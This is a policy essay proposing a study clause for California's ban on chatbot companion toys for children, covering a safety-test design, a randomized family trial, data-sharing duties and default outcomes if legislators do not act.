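| 31 May 2029 | The last family finishes its year in the trial |
| January to May 2028 | Families enrol |
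| 31 December 2027 | Researchers publish the safety test and the trial plan |
| 1 July 2027 | Money becomes available |

The starting date is realistic if legislators attach the clause to the June 2027 budget, because budget bills can take effect immediately. The draft would be due 25 months later. If it took as long as New York's mining study, it would come out in the last days of December 2029, still before the deadline for introducing bills.

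The clause itself could read like this:

1. **Question.** The study shall determine whether a toy with a companion chatbot raises the share of children with a serious sleep or behaviour problem from about 10% to 20% or more over one year. It shall also report any benefits.
2. **Body and money.** The California Council on Science and Technology shall carry out the study, with $5 million from the state.
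3. **Safety test.** The Council shall publish a test of 300,000 simulated conversations, keep some of the questions secret, and report the results for toys on sale elsewhere each December from 2028.
4. **Trial.** At least 400 families shall receive a toy that has passed the test. The Council shall choose half of them at random to have the chatbot switched off for the first year.
5. **Research exemption.** Researchers may use up to 1,000 banned toys, 30 days after notifying the Council, if an ethics board approves and families pay nothing.
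6. **Company data.** A company that wants to sell these toys in California after the ban shall give the Council incident counts and a random sample of conversations from toys sold elsewhere, without names. A company that supplies the trial shall keep the same model available until the trial ends.
7. **Decision.** Each house shall vote by 31 August 2030 on a bill that responds to the report.

The question is based on what supporters said the ban was for. In a press release from Senator Steve Padilla, Ted Lempert, the president of Children Now, said the bill would give California time to get safety standards right. The test could start with failures already on record, such as the tips on finding knives described in a California Assembly committee's analysis. The duty to report benefits addresses the Reason Foundation's complaint that a ban would deny children access to potentially beneficial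 technology.

The Council is a non-profit that the legislature helped set up to give the state scientific advice, and it has no stake in toy sales or in the ban. It can be late. Its study of fracking for the state was due at the start of 2015, and the last two volumes came out that July. This timetable could only just absorb a six-month delay, because legislators would have to amend a bill they had already introduced. The $5 million figure is a guess.

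The safety test is strict. A toy that gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 without one. But a toy that gives one in 300,000 would still fail 63% of the time, so legislators might prefer to allow a few failures of the less serious kinds. Every toy would also have to pass again after each change of model, because otherwise the certification would apply to software the toy no longer used. Retesting would be a significant expense for a small manufacturer.

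The last part of the clause says what happens if legislators do nothing:

| What the Council has reported | Default on 1 January 2031 |
|---|---|
| The trial rules out an increase as large as 10% to 20% | Toys that pass the test can go on sale |
| The trial finds a clear increase, possibly that large | The ban continues until 1 January 2033 |
| The trial can't settle the question | Companies can sell up to 30,000 toys that pass the test over two years, and must report every serious harm |
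| No final report by 1 June 2030 | The ban continues for a year after the report arrives, or until 1 January 2033 if that comes first |

The table includes the third row because inconclusive studies are so common. The state would let a limited number of children use the toys and count the reported harms, rather than extend the ban in the hope that another study would be conclusive. If companies sold all 30,000 and nobody reported a serious harm, the rate of serious harm would probably be below about 1 in 10,000, provided that parents and companies noticed and reported any harms.

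The fourth row favours people who want the ban, but only for two years. Toy companies would lose sales if the report were late, so they would have a reason to hand over their data promptly, whereas the current law lets them wait.

This approach faces reasonable objections. Some legislators won't want a scientific body's findings to decide what becomes legal, even though they could overrule the default at any time before it took effect, and a court might agree with them. Some parents will object to any trial that gives a four-year-old a chatbot, even one that has passed many tests. And a trial with 400 families can detect a doubling of a common problem but not a smaller effect, which could still matter a great deal across a million children.

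If California adopted only part of the clause, the funding and the research exemption should come first. Legislators can rewrite the default as late as August 2030, but a year-long trial that hasn't enrolled its families by mid-2028 will probably finish too late for them to use its results.
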